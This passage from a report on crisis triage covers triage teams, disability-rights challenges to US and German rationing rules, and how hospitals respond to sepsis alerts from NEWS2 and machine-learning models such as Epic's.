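Separating the triage decision from bedside care spares the treating doctor the conflict of duties that worried New York's planners. It also gives the decision to someone who has assessed every candidate for the ventilator.

Some planners also expected a separate team to be more consistent. The *North Carolina Protocol for Allocating Scarce Inpatient Critical Care Resources* (2020) recommends triage teams and review committees "to promote objectivity". According to *Optimizing Scarce Resource Allocation During COVID-19*, organisers in San Diego County wanted triage to work the same way in every hospital system, so they wrote job sheets for the teams and looked for triage officers who knew the situation across the region as well as in their own hospital.

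The main objection is that the people who know the patient best no longer take part in the decision. When planners in Minnesota debated this in 2020, some thought bedside clinicians were the right people both to evaluate patients and to tell families the result. Others wanted to bar them from triage altogether, to reduce bias and to spare them moral distress, the strain of taking part in something that conflicts with one's professional values.

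Triage teams are also hard to staff. A hospital short of intensive-care doctors has to take some of them off patient care to rank patients around the clock. One emergency physician in Washington State pointed out that the region had only one ethicist, and that the clinicians who might join a triage team already had full-time jobs.

Separating the roles also shifts distress to the triage team. In the Washington exercises described below, participants agreed that a separate team would protect bedside clinicians, but many found it hard not to feel personally responsible for the people they ranked low. It helped to remember that the team only estimated survival and that allocation came later. Some preferred not to know how many beds were free, because they would have been tempted to save one for a younger patient who might arrive later.

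### Fourteen hospitals, one state policy

Hospitals may implement this division of roles in very different ways even when their state recommends it. For *Minnesota Hospitals' Plans for Implementing Statewide Guidance* (2024), Riggan, Kesler and colleagues invited 23 Minnesota hospitals to describe their triage plans in the summer of 2020. Fourteen answered, and all of them had a plan or were developing one.

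The hospitals differed on who would work out the SOFA score. Five planned to have the electronic health record calculate it, and six relied on the bedside team. Others gave the job to a research nurse or the triage team. For the remaining judgements, such as how serious a patient's other illnesses were and how long the patient would need a ventilator, the hospitals planned to use bedside clinicians, triage teams, redeployed research nurses, and billing and coding specialists. One hospital excluded other illnesses from its assessment because chronic disease is more common in already disadvantaged groups.

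These choices could change a patient's rank. Some respondents doubted that an automated score would be accurate, particularly for brain function, and worried about how the software assigned points when a test result was missing. If the software treats a missing result as normal, a patient can look healthier than she is. A bedside doctor would know that nobody had done the test, but may also want her to get the ventilator.

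The planned triage teams also differed between hospitals. Two hospitals planned teams of three people or fewer, and five planned teams of more than ten. Eight hospitals would have let every member read the patient's full medical record, although the state's ethics guidance recommended keeping irrelevant characteristics from the team. Three did not allow the triage team and the clinical team to speak to each other directly.

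The hospitals were more generous about appeals than the University of California. All 14 respondents said that patients, the people who make decisions for them, or the bedside team could appeal. Appeals could go to a special appeals team, a review team that also audited past cases, the hospital's ethics leaders or, in one hospital, the chief executive or someone the chief executive chose.

Some of this variation came from two conflicting state documents in Minnesota. Under the ethics guidance, hospitals were to consider only whether a patient would survive to leave hospital, while the clinical instructions then in force also allowed them to consider survival two years later.

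The survey probably understates the variation across Minnesota. Riggan and colleagues invited people who had taken part in the statewide planning, and they were more likely than most to know the guidance and agree with it. One person answered for each hospital and may not have known every detail. The answers also describe what hospitals intended to do, since Minnesota never formally triggered crisis standards of care.

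### Triage teams in rehearsal

Washington State planned to rely more on judgement. It dropped SOFA from its triage algorithm, and its teams were to estimate each patient's chance of survival from a short form. Butler, Webster and colleagues observed 41 clinicians and ethicists rehearsing this in 12 sessions between December 2020 and February 2021, and interviewed 21 of them afterward (*Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*, 2022).

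Each team had at least two clinicians and someone with training or experience in ethics. After an hour of orientation, the team spent 90 minutes on real cases with the names removed. The form for each case included the patient's age, serious long-term illnesses, reason for admission and whether the patient was getting better or worse, but not race or sex. The team placed each patient in one of five prognostic categories. Four were ranges for the chance of surviving to hospital discharge, and the fifth was for a few conditions with an exceptionally poor outlook, such as persistent coma.

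Many participants wanted the information they would have had at the bedside. One critical care physician said they would normally look through the window and "eyeball somebody", and that much of what goes into that glance cannot be written down. Others could not work out why a patient was in hospital, or did not know who had filled in the form and whether to trust it. But another critical care physician warned that more information could lead to "decision paralysis" and introduce new biases. As the sessions went on, the teams stopped trying to reconstruct each patient's story and worked faster.

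Several participants chose the more optimistic category when they were unsure. "I'd rather overestimate someone's chance of survival than underestimate," one critical care physician said. In a shortage, this is kind only to some patients. If a team moves up everyone it is unsure about, those patients gain an advantage over others whose prognosis is clear. The top category also fills up, so more decisions are left to a lottery or some other tiebreaker.

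The teams also sometimes moved a patient up or down in priority for reasons outside their task, such as pregnancy or a long expected need for a scarce resource. Participants also caught themselves arguing for the best conceivable prognosis for each patient, as if they were the treating doctor. The ethicists helped by asking whether a decision was consistent with earlier ones.

*Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* reports a similar result from a Dutch exercise with more prescriptive rules. Eight teams from four hospitals triaged fictitious patients under the national guidelines. The teams based their decisions mainly on these, but some added their own considerations, for example to avoid ranking patients by age group. Intensive-care doctors often had the most influence. A triage team can therefore override a protocol without anyone outside the room knowing, and a treating doctor who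 may appeal only over a miscalculated score would struggle to challenge the decision.

The Washington researchers also compared the teams' predictions with what happened to the patients, using 11 of the 12 sessions. The teams spent a median of 102 seconds discussing each case. The median team correctly predicted whether a patient would survive to leave hospital in 71% of cases. That is only modestly better than predicting survival for every patient, which, judging from the error rates, would have been right nearly 60% of the time. Of the patients the teams expected to die, about a third survived.

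The survival categories worked best for the patients given the highest chance. In the first eight sessions, a median of 78% of patients in the highest category survived, against 42% in the second, 29% in the third and 33% in the lowest. The teams were too optimistic about the second category, which was supposed to mean a 50% to 75% chance of survival, as one would expect if they were rounding upward. They were too pessimistic about the lowest category, which was supposed to mean a chance below 25%. Some of this is probably luck, because there were only 38 different patients.

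Agreement between the teams was moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A patient's priority would have depended partly on which team was on duty. After the researchers changed the category limits and supplied example cases, agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.67, but only three teams tried the new version.

SOFA would have been more consistent than the teams, because two people with the same test results should get the same total. But at least three quarters of these patients had scores of 7 or less, and New York's rules hardly distinguish between scores in that range. The teams made finer distinctions between patients but disagreed about them.

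Several participants valued human deliberation for its own sake. "We could just have a computer do this work," one emergency physician said, explaining that they had chosen not to because of the human connection. Another said that struggling with a decision honoured the patient in a way that following an algorithm could not. Patients and families may well agree. Whether a team would make fewer mistakes than an algorithm is a separate question, and the exercise did not compare the two on the same cases.

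### Declared crises and undeclared rationing

Arizona, Idaho and Alaska were among the states that activated crisis standards of care in 2020 and 2021. Activation made formal triage possible, but triage teams did not necessarily begin ranking patients. In the Idaho doctor's account, beds went to patients in order of arrival.

In July 2020, after New York City's first and worst surge, Han and Koch wrote that no state or hospital had officially needed to use SOFA to allocate ventilators. They also advised against strictly following the checks at 48 and 120 hours in New York's protocol. Those checks assume that a patient who is going to recover will improve within days, as planners had expected with influenza. Patients with COVID-19 typically needed a ventilator for 10 to 14 days, so a hospital that applied the rules as written could have taken ventilators from patients who were recovering at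 a normal pace for the disease.

Some patients may have received less than normal care even where official triage never began. In Minnesota, some hospitals had acute shortages at times in 2020 and 2021, according to Riggan and colleagues, but the state never triggered the crisis standards under which the triage teams were to work. A doctor in such a hospital has too many patients for the beds and no triage officer to ask. Several clinicians in the interview study described earlier believed that they, too, had worked through shortages without official triage.

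The way planners defined a crisis contributed to this. The University of California working group said that individual clinicians must not adopt crisis standards at the bedside. This is a sensible protection against arbitrary rationing, but it works only if the authorities act in time. If they wait, the bedside clinician still has to choose who gets the next bed while officially providing ordinary care.

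ASPR TRACIE gave a similar account in its federal template for hospitals, reporting that formal triage teams ran into many difficulties during the worst surges. Hospitals had trouble deciding when to call the team, for instance whether it should help ration dialysis or only decide when to remove life support. Some teams also had the wrong members for the shortage they faced. As a result, many clinicians made allocation decisions without clinical or institutional support. The template gives no number for these clinicians and draws on experience in several places without presenting a survey, so it is better evidence that the problem occurred than of how widespread it was.

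### Implicit triage

The template warns in particular against implicit triage, in which a clinician withholds a treatment they would normally give, because it seems inappropriate in the circumstances, without telling the patient and family why. In its example, a doctor decides not to put in a breathing tube for an elderly patient and tells the family that it "wouldn't help", when nobody knows the prognosis.

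Such a decision bypasses every safeguard in the written protocols. No triage officer compares the patient with others, and there may be no score for a committee to check. A family who think they have been told a medical fact will not know to ask the attending to appeal. ASPR TRACIE adds that clinicians often make these decisions without enough information about prognosis, and that bias, especially about age, can affect them.

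The doctor may be acting in good faith. Even in ordinary times, doctors often decide that a treatment would not help a dying patient, and one critical care physician in the Washington study compared this familiar work to triage. The difference is whether the shortage changed the decision. If the doctor would have used the breathing tube had there been no shortage, the patient is going without it because of other patients, and "it wouldn't help" is untrue.

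To prevent this, the template tells hospitals to keep starting treatment unless there is clear evidence of overwhelming mortality. A clinician who wants to withhold it must consult an experienced colleague, except when such judgements are part of their usual work, as when a neurosurgeon assesses a catastrophic head injury.

### Consultation instead of a score

The template also departs from the pre-pandemic plans by rejecting SOFA as the primary means of allocating scarce resources, citing the score's inaccuracy and the problem with its kidney points. Staff may still use SOFA to track how ill patients are. For treatment decisions, they are to assess each patient individually, considering the particular disease and other conditions, and looking only at short-term survival, for example over the next six months.

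How much consultation a clinician needs depends on what the patient stands to lose:

| Risk to patients | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Giving the most capable ventilators to patients with the most complex needs | The clinical team, if the decision is within its usual practice |
| Moderate | Shortening dialysis sessions; rationing a drug | The clinician, together with the ICU director and the chief medical officer on call where no hospital guidance covers the case |
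| High | Withdrawing life support that a patient would normally keep; choosing between patients who need the same ventilator | A triage team |

The triage team consists of the chief medical officer or a deputy, two critical care clinicians who are not treating the patient, and an ethicist, and is small enough to meet by video at any time. Bedside clinicians may not take a patient off a ventilator on their own if the patient would normally stay on it. The template keeps the old separation of roles for the most serious decisions but lets the treating doctor take part in less serious ones. It also addresses a weakness of the earlier plans by giving a doctor with a difficult choice about dialysis someone to call even if nobody has convened a triage team.

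When a consultation settles a new kind of problem, the hospital is supposed to turn the answer into guidance for everyone. If an ICU director agrees to shorten one patient's dialysis, for example, the next doctor should not have to negotiate the same question again. This would make individual assessment more consistent over time, but it depends on exhausted staff recording these decisions during a surge.

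Nobody has shown that this arrangement saves more lives than a score. *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults During Crisis-Level Shortages* (Nates, Sicoutris, Jayaprakash and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a 21-member Society of Critical Care Medicine panel that searched for evidence to replace expert opinion. The panel found too little evidence to recommend for or against using a formal triage tool when ICU beds are limited. It also made no recommendation on whether clinicians' judgement is better than prioritising patients by time. Its only positive recommendation was conditional, and it was to involve palliative care early for patients at high risk of dying.

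A hospital that adopts the template does so on its own responsibility. ASPR TRACIE states that the template is not official policy of the Department of Health and Human Services or the department's emergency preparedness agency, and contains no guidance or direction from either. Legal protection for clinicians varies from state to state. The template therefore makes the chief medical officer responsible for coordinating the triage team's work with any state action to permit triage decisions and protect the people who make them.

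## How civil-rights law and courts changed triage rules

An appeal inside a hospital can correct a miscalculated score but doesn't change the scoring rules. In 2020, disabled people in the United States and Germany challenged those rules before any hospital had applied them to the people complaining. The Americans complained mainly to a federal agency, which negotiated changes state by state. In Germany, the challenge went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ordered lawmakers to act and, four years later, struck down the law they had passed.

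### The American complaints of 2020

Disability organisations began filing complaints with the HHS Office for Civil Rights in March 2020. The office enforces the federal laws that forbid disability discrimination by recipients of federal health money, including state health departments and nearly all hospitals. On March 28 it told these recipients in a bulletin not to deny care because of stereotypes, assessments of a patient's quality of life, or judgements about a disabled person's worth.

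Alabama was the first state to settle. Its 2010 ventilator plan had described people with severe intellectual disability or moderate to severe dementia as possibly poor candidates for a ventilator. In April the state withdrew the plan and agreed not to put similar provisions in a new one. Pennsylvania followed a week later by removing criteria that automatically ranked people lower for having particular disabilities.

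The revisions in Tennessee and Utah that summer made more extensive changes to the scoring. Between them, they replaced blanket exclusions with individual assessments based on the best available objective medical evidence about each patient. They limited the prognosis to short-term survival and barred hospitals from ranking disabled patients lower because they might need more or longer care. Hospitals also had to adjust the score where a disability would distort it.

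A SOFA score may need adjusting for disability because it includes the Glasgow Coma Scale, which tests speech. A man who has never been able to speak gets the lowest mark for speech, however alert he is, so his total on the scale cannot exceed 11 out of 15. That gives him two SOFA points before he falls ill. If pneumonia adds six more, his SOFA score is 8, and under New York's rules he drops from the highest priority group to the middle one because of his speech. The civil-rights requirement to allow for his disability obliges the triage officer to take those two points off, an override that a doctor might otherwise have had to argue for.

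Individual assessment doesn't guarantee a disabled patient a ventilator. She can still rank low if the evidence indicates that she will probably die of her present illness. Individual assessment also restores some of the discretion that planners had tried to remove, and the Washington rehearsals showed how differently teams can assess the same patient. The federal office settled these complaints by agreement, so the changes depended on what each state accepted, and a hospital in another state could still have an older plan.

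### Ventilator users in New York

New York's 2015 guidelines did not apply triage to people who used a ventilator every day at home or in a nursing facility, as long as they stayed there. If they went to an acute-care hospital, the triage officer was to assess them like everyone else, and they could lose the ventilator they depended on to someone with a better score.

The argument for letting hospitals reallocate long-term users' ventilators is equal treatment. If these users were exempt, a hospital would have to leave a ventilator with one of them even when another patient was much more likely to survive. But the rule also gives a ventilator user with a fever a strong reason to avoid the hospital, because she could lose her ventilator there. If she owns it, the hospital would be taking her personal equipment rather than declining to lend her its own. The Tennessee and Utah revisions protected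 personal ventilators from reallocation.

Disability Rights New York, the advocacy group Not Dead Yet and several ventilator users sued the state's governor in federal court in October 2020 over New York's triage guidelines. Unlike someone who files a complaint with a federal agency, a plaintiff in federal court must show an actual or imminent injury. The guidelines were voluntary and no hospital was yet following them, so a ventilator user had to show that a hospital was likely to do so. If she waited until one did, she would have no time to sue.

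### The 2024 federal rule

In May 2024 HHS wrote much of what it had negotiated with the states into a regulation under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, the main federal ban on disability discrimination by recipients of federal money. The regulation, which is separate from the rule on decision-support tools discussed earlier, forbids hospitals to deny or limit treatment based on bias or stereotypes about a disability, a judgment that the patient would burden others, or a belief that a disabled life is worth less.

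The regulation still lets a doctor refuse a treatment for a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason, such as evidence that it will not work for the patient. A plan would break the rule if it ranked a woman with dementia lower because her life seemed less worth saving, but it might not if it did so because she was unlikely to survive her pneumonia. Much then depends on how good the evidence is. The regulation took effect in July 2024, and Texas and 16 other states challenged it in court that September.

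### Germany's Constitutional Court orders a law

Germany had no statute on triage when COVID-19 arrived. Doctors had recommendations from their professional societies, which put the likelihood of survival first. Several people with severe disabilities complained to the Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) that this left them unprotected. They argued that the legislature's inaction also threatened their human dignity and their rights to life and health, according to the Court's press release, *Der Gesetzgeber muss Vorkehrungen zum Schutz behinderter Menschen*.

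The Court agreed in December 2021 that lawmakers had breached a duty by making no provision to prevent triage from disadvantaging people because of a disability, which the constitution forbids. According to the summary by HRR-Strafrecht, a criminal-law journal, this protection also covers people whose chronic illness limits their ability to live independently over the longer term. This matters in intensive care, where many patients are chronically ill but few would describe themselves as disabled.

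The order dealt only with discrimination, but on the day it was published, the legal scholar Dederer (2021) argued in *Keine Triage ohne gesetzliche Grundlage* that a rule against disadvantaging disabled patients would make sense only as part of a general triage law. Doctors who may not consider disability still need to know which criteria to use.

### What the 2022 law required

The federal parliament responded by passing section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which came into force in December 2022. It applied when a communicable disease caused or contributed to a shortage of life-sustaining intensive care, and it then covered every patient who needed a bed, including someone with a head injury. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) and Alpmann Schmidt's *Triage-Regelungen verfassungswidrig* (2026), a case analysis for law students, set out the main requirements.

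- Criterion: doctors could consider only the patient's current and short-term probability of survival. Disability, age and frailty were not to count.
- Reallocation: once a patient had been given treatment, doctors could not take it away to give it to someone else.
- Decision: two experienced intensive-care specialists had to examine the patients independently and agree.
- Disagreement: a third specialist joined them, and the majority decided.
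- Record: hospitals had to document the allocation and notify the authorities.

Suppose two patients need the one free bed, a woman with a muscle disease and a man who was healthy until last week. One specialist thinks the woman is more likely to survive, and the other thinks the man is. Under section 5c of the German law, the third specialist would settle the disagreement before the decision, and no points score would be final. Under the University of California's procedure, the same disagreement would not be grounds for an appeal.

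The German law would have ruled out large parts of the American protocols. White and Lo's two points for an illness that shortens life by years and their use of age to break ties would both have failed its survival criterion. New York's goal of short-term survival is much closer to that criterion, but section 5c would have prohibited the reallocations that can follow New York's checks at 48 and 120 hours.

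### Why the Court struck the law down

Fourteen specialists in emergency and intensive care, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged section 5c. The Court decided the case on September 23, 2025, and published its decision on November 4. The doctors won, but for reasons that leave most of the argument about triage unsettled.

The complainants had relied on two rights. One was freedom of conscience, and the Court rejected this part of the complaint. As the Library of Congress explains, the judges accepted that a treatment decision can involve a doctor's conscience, but the complainants had described their work in intensive care only in general terms, when they needed to point to specific decisions.

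The other was the freedom to practise an occupation. For doctors, this includes therapeutic freedom, which is the freedom to treat each patient by professional standards without instructions from others on medical matters. In the passages that Alpmann Schmidt quotes, the Court describes this as discretion over whether and how to treat. Section 5c set the criteria doctors had to use and how they had to reach a decision, so it directly restricted that freedom.

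Such a restriction can be lawful, but only if the body that imposes it has the power to do so. Under the German constitution, the states make the law unless the constitution gives the power to the federation. The Court went through the possible sources of federal power and rejected each:

- The federation may pass measures against communicable diseases. These must aim to contain or prevent disease, and section 5c did neither. It dealt with a shortage that a pandemic had already caused.
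- The federation may legislate on public welfare. In health matters this power gives way to the more specific ones, and cannot be used to fill gaps between them.
- The federation may regulate contracts, including those between doctors and patients. Section 5c applied whether or not there was a contract, for example when a patient arrived unconscious.
- Some matters by their nature belong to the whole country. A uniform triage rule might be more convenient, but the Court saw no reason why the states could not write workable rules themselves.

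The Court did not decide whether the survival criterion, the two-doctor procedure or the ban on reallocation would be acceptable in a law from a legislature with the power to pass it. Two of the eight judges dissented from striking the section down. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the notice in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt), declares all of section 5c void. The ruling applies retroactively, as if the section had never been in force.

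The decision therefore gives doctors less protection than it first seems to. It recognises their professional judgement as a constitutional right, so only a valid law can restrict it. But a German state could pass nearly the same rules, and doctors would then have to persuade a court that the rules themselves are unconstitutional.

*Schutzpflicht mit 16 Adressaten* (2025), a commentary on the constitutional-law site Verfassungsblog, complained that the Court had first found "the legislature" in breach of its duty and then told the same legislature that it was the wrong one to act. The states had not expected to have to legislate. According to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Gesetzentwurf zur sogenannten Triage* (2025), the city's government told a legislator in January 2022 that only the federation could propose a triage law.

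### Legal criteria against medical judgement

Doctors' organisations welcomed the ruling. The Bremen medical chamber did so in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), noting that two of the complainants worked in nearby Bremerhaven. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the Hesse medical chamber's journal, Hessisches Ärzteblatt, went further and argued that a law can never regulate triage. In its view, each decision has to combine a medical assessment of the individual case with ethics, humanity and responsibility.

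That is a stronger claim than the Court made, since the judges left the states free to legislate. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 order, which still requires lawmakers to protect disabled patients. Doctors can reasonably say that no statute foresees every patient, but that doesn't mean lawmakers can't bar them from weighing certain considerations.

Disability organisations answer that avoiding discrimination is not a medical skill. In April 2026 the Deutscher Behindertenrat, the umbrella body of German disability organisations, warned in its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)* that staff may associate a disability with other illnesses or a poor recovery without checking whether this is true of the patient. The council accepts that medical staff on the spot should make the final decision, within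 legal limits. But it wants them to record the facts and assumptions behind each decision, consult nurses and doctors who are not treating the patient, and work alongside a patient advocate trained to notice stereotypes.

These safeguards would make a doctor's biased judgement easier to see while still letting doctors exercise judgement. They would also take time, which is short in a crisis. A hospital that could not staff a triage team in 2020 would also struggle to find an advocate at night.

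The harder dispute is over the ban on reallocation, which doctors who oppose fixed rules say can cause more deaths. Suppose a man with a severe chronic illness has been on the last ventilator for six days and has a 30% chance of surviving. A woman arrives who would have an 80% chance with the ventilator, and either patient will die without it. Under the ban, he keeps it. If hospitals faced this choice 100 times, they would save an average of 30 people instead of 80. The German simulation described earlier supports the same conclusion, although it counted only deaths in the ICU.

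The Deutscher Behindertenrat (German Disability Council) wants to keep the ban on reallocating a ventilator while treatment still makes medical sense for the patient using it. Its members have reason to fear that prejudice will affect survival estimates. If a doctor underestimates a patient's chances because of his disability, the patient loses his ventilator to a mistake that nobody can later prove. When the patient on the ventilator has an estimated 30% chance of survival and the patient waiting for it has an 80% chance, the doctor would have to be badly wrong for reallocation to lead to more deaths. When the estimates are 55% and 65%, a modest error is enough, and ICU scores are not accurate enough to rule one out. Allowing reallocation only when the gap is wide would avoid many of the closest calls, but it would still take ventilators from patients who might have lived.

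The ban also limits when doctors can use the survival criterion. Patients mostly arrive one at a time, so doctors compare them only when two need the same free bed at once. Otherwise the bed goes to whoever came first. This protects a disabled patient who is already in the ICU, but not one who arrives after the last bed is taken.

The council says that if several patients each have a real prospect of surviving intensive care, doctors must not rank them by how good that prospect is. This would rule out using SOFA or any similar score to choose between them, and the council does not propose another method. A lottery would fit its principles, but a reasonably accurate score can save more lives.

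### What governs triage in Germany now

No federal triage statute has replaced section 5c. The law firm Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025) advised that the section can no longer bind doctors and that the ruling also affects their risk of criminal liability. Ending the statutory ban did not authorize reallocation. German lawyers have long disputed whether a doctor who takes a ventilator from a patient who still needs it commits a homicide, and that question is open again. The constitutional ban on disability discrimination still applies, and professional recommendations again provide most of the practical detail.

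The states have the power to legislate and have been looking for a common text. In *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, the Green legislator Wahlen (2025) asked Berlin's government which interim rules applied in the city. The government named none, said that no triage situation currently existed, and wanted the same requirements in all 16 states. In Bremen, the opposition Christian Democrats filed a motion in January 2026 for an interim state rule that would preserve doctors' freedom to decide within clear legal limits (CDU-Fraktion in der Bremischen Bürgerschaft, *Menschenwürde garantieren*, 2026). The state health ministers put a uniform approach to triage on the agenda of their June 2026 conference (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift*, 2026).

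## How a sepsis alert becomes an instruction to staff

A hospital needs only an internal protocol to tell nurses how to respond to a sepsis alert, whereas it took a constitutional ruling to settle who may write triage law in Germany. Managers decide how high the estimated risk must be before an alert appears, who sees it, what that person must do next, and who can call off the response. A nurse's freedom to disagree depends mostly on those decisions, and much less on whether the estimate comes from a table of points or a neural network.

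### NEWS2 and its fixed responses

NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, is a points score that British hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse. The nurse measures breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, systolic blood pressure, pulse and level of consciousness, as the Royal College of General Practitioners' *NEWS2 score for assessing the patient at risk of deterioration* explains, and adds points for abnormal readings. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets out what has to follow:

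| NEWS2 score | Minimum monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Continue routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | Every 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to monitor more often or call for help |
| 3 in one measurement | Hourly | The nurse informs the medical team, which decides whether to escalate |
| 5–6 | Hourly | The nurse immediately informs the medical team and requests an urgent assessment |
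| 7 or more | Continuous | The nurse immediately informs a doctor of at least specialist registrar level; a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment |

The nurse can decide for herself whether to call the medical team only while the patient's total NEWS score is below 5 and no single measurement scores 3. *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) describes a total of 5 as the key threshold for an urgent response. Once the total reaches 5, she must call the team even if she thinks the patient looks well.

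A hypothetical patient two days out of surgery scores two NEWS2 points each for his fast breathing and fast pulse, and one each for his oxygen level, blood pressure and temperature. His total is 7, so he gets an emergency assessment. He also gets antibiotics only if someone suspects an infection, because NEWS2 measures how ill he is but doesn't identify the cause.

When staff suspect an infection and the patient scores 7 or more, England's guideline body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), classes the patient as at high risk. Under NICE's *Managing suspected sepsis*, part of a guideline from November 2025, a doctor at least in the second year after medical school must urgently assess the patient and consider other diagnoses. Staff take blood for many tests and give broad-spectrum antibiotics within an hour of calculating the score. They also start intravenous fluids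 within an hour of identifying the high risk, "unless contraindicated". They give the fluids 250 millilitres at a time and reassess the patient after each dose.

NICE leaves room for judgement at several points. If a patient scores 5 or 6, with three of those points from one measurement, the clinician works out the likely cause. If it is the infection, the patient moves up to high risk. Otherwise, for example if the cause is an existing condition, the patient stays at moderate risk and staff can delay antibiotics for up to three hours while they look for a diagnosis. Clinicians can also raise a patient's risk level above what the score indicates if they have other reasons for concern. In NICE's *Rationale and impact*, the guideline committee describes NEWS2 as an aid to clinical decisions, not a replacement for clinical judgement. NICE's draft update of June 2026, *Suspected sepsis in people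 aged 16 or over*, adds the option of a procalcitonin blood test and leaves the score thresholds unchanged.

A doctor can also change the score that triggers the next call. Under additional guidance from the Royal College of Physicians, the patient should have a written treatment plan that includes an individual trigger score. This could spare a nurse from summoning a registrar every hour for someone whose chronic lung disease always gives him a high score, but the nurse cannot set the new trigger herself.

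### An alert inside the patient record

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a machine-learning model, in 2018. Every 15 minutes, it automatically calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the patient's record. When the score passes a threshold, an alert appears on the screen of a clinician using the record.

For *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (2024), Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues interviewed five resident doctors and five nurses who used the first version of the system at a Chicago hospital. Most were positive or neutral about the system, and they liked being able to order laboratory tests directly from the alert. But the alert did not make clear why it had appeared, and they could not reopen it once they had closed it. A nurse who wanted to discuss an alert with a doctor therefore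 had little information to share. The clinicians dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment or concerned patients already being evaluated for sepsis. Some alerts reached clinicians outside the patient's main team, and others interrupted emergencies.

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before outside researchers tested it thoroughly. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) applied it to the records of 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all hospitalized patients. Its AUC, a measure of how well it distinguished patients with sepsis from those without, was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. An alert could have made the most difference for patients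 with sepsis whose antibiotics were delayed, but the model flagged only 183 of them.

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals.

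A sepsis alert is of little use if it arrives after the doctor has recognised the illness. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* summarises a study by Kamran and colleagues of 77,582 patients. The first version of the model had an accuracy of only 0.62 when the researchers counted just the predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor had started treatment.

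Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems. It was more accurate than the old version on the same patients, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. Its accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers counted just the predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the model typically flagged those patients about 2 to 10 hours before they met the criteria for sepsis.

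At all four sites, most of the patients the model flagged still did not have sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied between sites from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more alerts than it expected, or miss far more patients. The headline accuracy figures cover a whole hospital stay, but a nurse has to respond to each alert when it appears. Accuracy in predicting sepsis within the next four hours was between 0.75 and 0.86.

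According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The 2021 results are therefore out of date for only some hospitals.

Hospitals also used general deterioration scores during the pandemic to identify COVID-19 patients on ordinary wards who might soon need intensive care. One such score, NEWS2, adds the same two points whether a patient is on a little extra oxygen or a great deal, so a patient's lungs could get much worse without the total changing. A nurse who noticed that a patient needed more and more oxygen had to call for help on her own judgement. Epic sells a machine-learned alternative, the Deterioration Index. TechTarget reported that researchers at Northwell Health pooled outside tests of Epic's tools and found an accuracy of 0.79 for the index and 0.65 for the Sepsis Model.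 Those figures cover hospital patients generally, so they are weak evidence of how either tool performed in COVID-19 patients.

### A nurse between the model and the doctor

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina sends its alerts to a nurse who is not treating the patient. Its system, Sepsis Watch, uses a deep-learning model that estimates every hour whether each emergency department patient will meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within four hours. The inputs include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and drugs. A tablet app shows a card for each patient, coloured black if the patient already meets the definition and red, orange or yellow for high, medium or low risk.

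A nurse from the rapid-response team, which normally attends patients who suddenly deteriorate, watches the cards from elsewhere in the hospital. When a card is black or red, she reads the patient's chart and calls the attending physician in the emergency department. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that staff order and complete each part of the treatment bundle, a standard set of tests and treatments. If the physician disagrees, the nurse normally takes no further action.

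For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of these nurses and seven of the doctors in early 2019. Doctors paid more attention to phone calls than to pop-ups but found the calls disruptive, particularly when they contained no new information. One doctor had noticed that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The nurses thought the model was accurate but could not explain its scores when doctors asked. Some waited for more information to appear in the chart before calling, which used up part of the time the model was supposed to save.

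The nurses also deferred to the doctors. One said she did not argue with a doctor who wasn't worried about sepsis, because "They are the physician." This is reasonable when the doctor has examined the patient and the nurse has only seen a screen, but it means that the nurse's review mostly filters out false alarms and does much less to catch a doctor's mistake. Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to design the system, so the interviews may give a slightly too favorable picture. Duke later changed the procedure so that nurses no longer had to call about patients if the doctor had already treated them for sepsis or clearly ruled it out.

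### An alert the doctor has to answer

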